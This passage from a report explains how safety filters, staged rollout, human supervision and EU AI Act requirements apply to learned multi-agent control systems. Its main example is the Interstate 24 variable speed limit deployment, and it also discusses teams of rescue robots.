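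The largest trial with vehicles did not test a jointly trained team either. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium sent 100 partly automated cars onto Interstate 24 during five morning rush hours, after training more than 150 drivers. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the consortium tried controllers based on mathematical models as well as AI. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers and calls the algorithms "single-agent" in its subtitle. In such training, according to *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one car with a learned controller typically drives behind a recording of real traffic, and 24 simulated human drivers follow it. A car trained this way can smooth traffic without having practised with another car that has a learned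 controller.

The experiments with warehouse robots, power networks and drones described earlier all took place in simulation.

### How an action filter works

An action filter, or shield, checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that breaks a safety rule. The filter on Interstate 24 enforces a rule from the US manual on traffic signs. Where signs warn of slowing traffic, the speed limit may drop by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Limits of 70 and 50 are each legal, but a 70 sign followed directly by a 50 sign breaks the rule.

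Training encourages the agents to follow this rule but cannot guarantee it. The filter therefore removes the illegal options before an agent chooses:

$$A^{i}_{\text{invalid}}=\{a:\ a>a^{i-1}+10\}$$

Here $a^{i-1}$ is the limit at the next sign downstream. Suppose traffic has stopped just beyond the last sign:

1. The agent at the last sign acts first and picks 30.
2. A speed-matching rule adjusts the choice if it is an extreme one, 30 or 70, and does not fit the measured traffic. Here it leaves the 30 alone.
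3. The next agent upstream may now choose only 30 or 40, even if traffic at its sign is still fast. It picks 40.
4. The agent after that may choose up to 50, and so on back along the road. Approaching drivers pass 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 in turn, over about two miles.
5. When every sign has a limit, the program lowers any that exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
6. It then removes isolated peaks. A sequence of 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.
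7. The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again and posts them.

Because the agents choose in order, the filter only has to compare each sign with its neighbour, rather than check the roughly 6 × 10²³ possible combinations of limits on the 34 westbound signs. Every agent has a legal choice, because a limit of 30 is always allowed.

The rules can still conflict. For example, roadworks might cap one sign at 50 while the sign before it shows 70. Step 5 applies the cap, but the published formulas do not then adjust the earlier sign, so drivers would meet a drop of 20. The last check is meant to catch such cases. Engineers therefore have to test safety rules in combination, just as they test agents.

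A filter also blocks only what its rules describe. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a driver passed a sign showing a limit of 50 and then ran into traffic moving at less than 10 miles per hour. A sign can show 50 there without breaking any of these rules.

### When each agent has to filter its own actions

The highway filter depends on each agent receiving its neighbour's choice, which rescue robots with unreliable radios cannot count on. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a doorway that is wide enough for one. Each can enter or wait, and they collide only if both enter. A central filter can allow three of the four combinations. Without communication, each robot needs its own set of permitted actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, such that every combination is safe:

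$$A_1\times A_2\subseteq A_{\text{safe}}$$

If both sets include "enter", the robots can collide. The designers must therefore give one robot priority in advance and make the other wait, which leaves at most two of the three safe combinations. If they make both robots wait, the team is safe but makes no progress.

Finding such sets is harder when the robots have different information, because each robot's permitted actions must be safe in every situation it cannot rule out. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies filters of this kind. In its experiments, the filters could make teams safer without reducing task performance.

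Most filters also need a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a single agent. A program takes the model and a safety requirement, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks the risky actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that filters can rule out violations in theory, but often need such a model, a known set of safe states or an outside supervisor. A highway authority can list the legal limits, but nobody has a reliable model of how a collapsed building will shift.

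### What six months on the road showed

Zhang and colleagues counted how often the learned policy set the limit and how often a rule changed it. The table shows each as a percentage of decisions.

| What set the limit | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 81.3 | 78.4 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Speed-matching rule | 1.8 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
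| Legal maximum | 16.1 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Removal of isolated peaks | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Learned policy, only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, the policy operates "up to 98%" of the time. That figure excludes signs with lower maximums and is averaged over the whole day, including quiet hours when 70 is the obvious choice. Even without those signs, the rules changed about one in seven decisions in the eastbound peak. The table also counts a decision as the policy's own if the filter had already removed the option the policy would have preferred, so it does not show how much the team depends on the filter.

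The researchers could check the warnings unusually well because a separate network of cameras tracks every vehicle on about four miles of the road. They counted a warning as successful if a sign showed 30 before a driver reached traffic slower than that. Over 15 weekday mornings, the learned system gave 88.6 per cent of the warnings it should have given. An older rule-based program, which ran alongside without controlling the signs, would have given 74.4 per cent. False warnings were equally rare for both systems, at under 2 per cent.

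When the researchers scored the learned system with the same radar sensors that feed the agents, its success rate rose to 98.0 per cent. The share of missed warnings was therefore nearly six times as high when measured by the cameras as when measured by the radar. An operator who has only the robots' own reports of success would likewise undercount their failures.

The evidence on crashes is much weaker. The abstract reports a 26 per cent lower crash rate, which seems to combine a 14 per cent fall when the signs showed reduced limits with a 12 per cent rise when they did not. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, fell by half. The count covers the year from June 2023, but the older program controlled the signs for more than eight months of it. So even if these figures show that variable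 limits help, they cannot show that learned agents set them better than the older program did.

### Staged rollout and fallback

Before the launch, the agents received live traffic data for more than two months without controlling any signs. Engineers similarly watch each new version on live data for about a month, then test it with the traffic centre's software against a checklist before releasing it. A copy of the live system runs in parallel so that they can spot disruptions. They had released 16 versions by December 2024.

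A trial on live data can reveal bad sensor readings and strange choices by the agents. Zhang and colleagues also used real data to measure how far the road differed from the simulator, and found that the policy could handle the difference. But such a trial cannot show how drivers will react to the speed limits the agents choose, because drivers do not see them. A similar trial for a rescue team would compare the robots' proposed moves with those of human crews, but it would not show what happens after a robot moves a beam.

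A conventional controller can take over if a learned policy fails, but in a team the switch also needs testing. If one robot in a team of four changes to a simple rule-based program, the other three have to work with a partner they never trained with. They may perform worse with that partner, even though it is predictable, than with a familiar one that is slightly faulty. Engineers should therefore test mixed teams or switch all four robots at once.

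### What one person can supervise

The 67 signs produce 134 decisions a minute, too many for a person to approve each one. Reviewing only the decisions that a rule has changed would not help much, because there are still about 15 a minute in the westbound peak.

Staff at the traffic centre oversee the agents, monitor the road, record incidents and can set lower maximum speed limits for events such as roadworks. The agents often react before the staff have recorded a problem. On average, they responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute, while the centre's records began more than nine minutes after the congestion started, and 209 of the 546 events had no matching record. Some staff now treat an unusual change in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and check nearby cameras.

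A runtime monitor could count how often the rules change the agents' decisions and raise an alarm when the rate is unusual for the time of day. This would take almost no computation and could show that conditions no longer match those in training. It would miss mistakes that break no rule, such as the limit of 50 before the jam.

How many agents one person can supervise depends on how much harm each can do before anyone reacts. In the trial with 100 cars, every car had a driver. One traffic centre can supervise 67 signs because each sign can only show one of a few legal speed limits. Four robots moving rubble make fewer decisions, but one bad decision could be irreversible.

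### When European law applies

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. According to the European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, AI that adjusts traffic lights directly affects road safety, but a platform that only analyses traffic does not. Software that warns of a power cut and leaves the response to an operator is not high-risk either. By this reasoning, speed-limit signs like those in Tennessee would probably be high-risk in Europe.

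The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component and postponed the requirements. AI that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules just by describing signal control as traffic optimisation. In December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The dates are as follows:

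| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including road traffic and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as many warehouse robots, through separate machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that retrains a team's shared network will have to judge whether the retraining counts as a significant design change.

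Aviation has its own rules, which matter for teams of drones. Since July 2026, the Commission has had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. These requirements will therefore apply to drone operators through aviation law, in whatever form the Commission gives them.

### What the law asks for and what engineers can show

Three articles of the AI Act are most relevant to learned teams. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the transparency duties, including what the instructions for use must contain. *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table pairs their main requirements with the evidence an engineer could offer today.

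| Demand | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State the tested accuracy and robustness, and what could reduce them (13, 15) | Tests with faults added, and independent checks like the highway cameras | An agreed list of faults and a pass mark |
| Help users to interpret the output (13) | Charts, answers to questions and decision trees | Proof that the explanation matches what caused a joint decision |
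| Let people spot anomalies and avoid over-reliance (14) | Logs of corrected actions, and user studies of explanations | Trials in which people supervise a team whose reliability changes |
| Let people override the system or stop it safely (14) | Takeover controls and conventional fallback programs | Tests of partial takeovers and of stopping a whole team in mid-task |
| Withstand faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems (15) | Robust training, tests with missing agents and cross-play | Results for combined faults and for partners from other suppliers |

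The duty to provide a safe stop is harder to meet for a team than for one machine. A robot that freezes while holding one end of a beam may be safe itself but endanger another robot. If speed-limit signs returned to 70 whenever someone pressed the stop button, drivers approaching a jam would lose their warning. The supplier therefore has to define a safe state for the whole team and show that the team can reach it from any state it may be in.

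Article 14 also requires suppliers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the law's term for over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause this bias. Having to oversee two decisions a second is one such working condition, because an operator who has been warned about over-reliance still lacks the time to check them.

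Article 15 uses "resilient" broadly, to mean withstanding errors and faults. A supplier could probably satisfy that wording by testing how the team performs during a fault, without testing how it recovers afterwards. The article sets no minimum score and requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

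The technical standards meant to supply the detail are late, which is one reason the European Union postponed the requirements. In December 2025, the Spanish regulator AESIA (2025) noted that the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development. The American rule on speed limits is far easier to apply, because a computer can check every pair of signs for a drop of more than 10 miles per hour. Nobody can check whether a team's robustness is "appropriate" until someone decides which faults the team must survive and how much performance it may lose.
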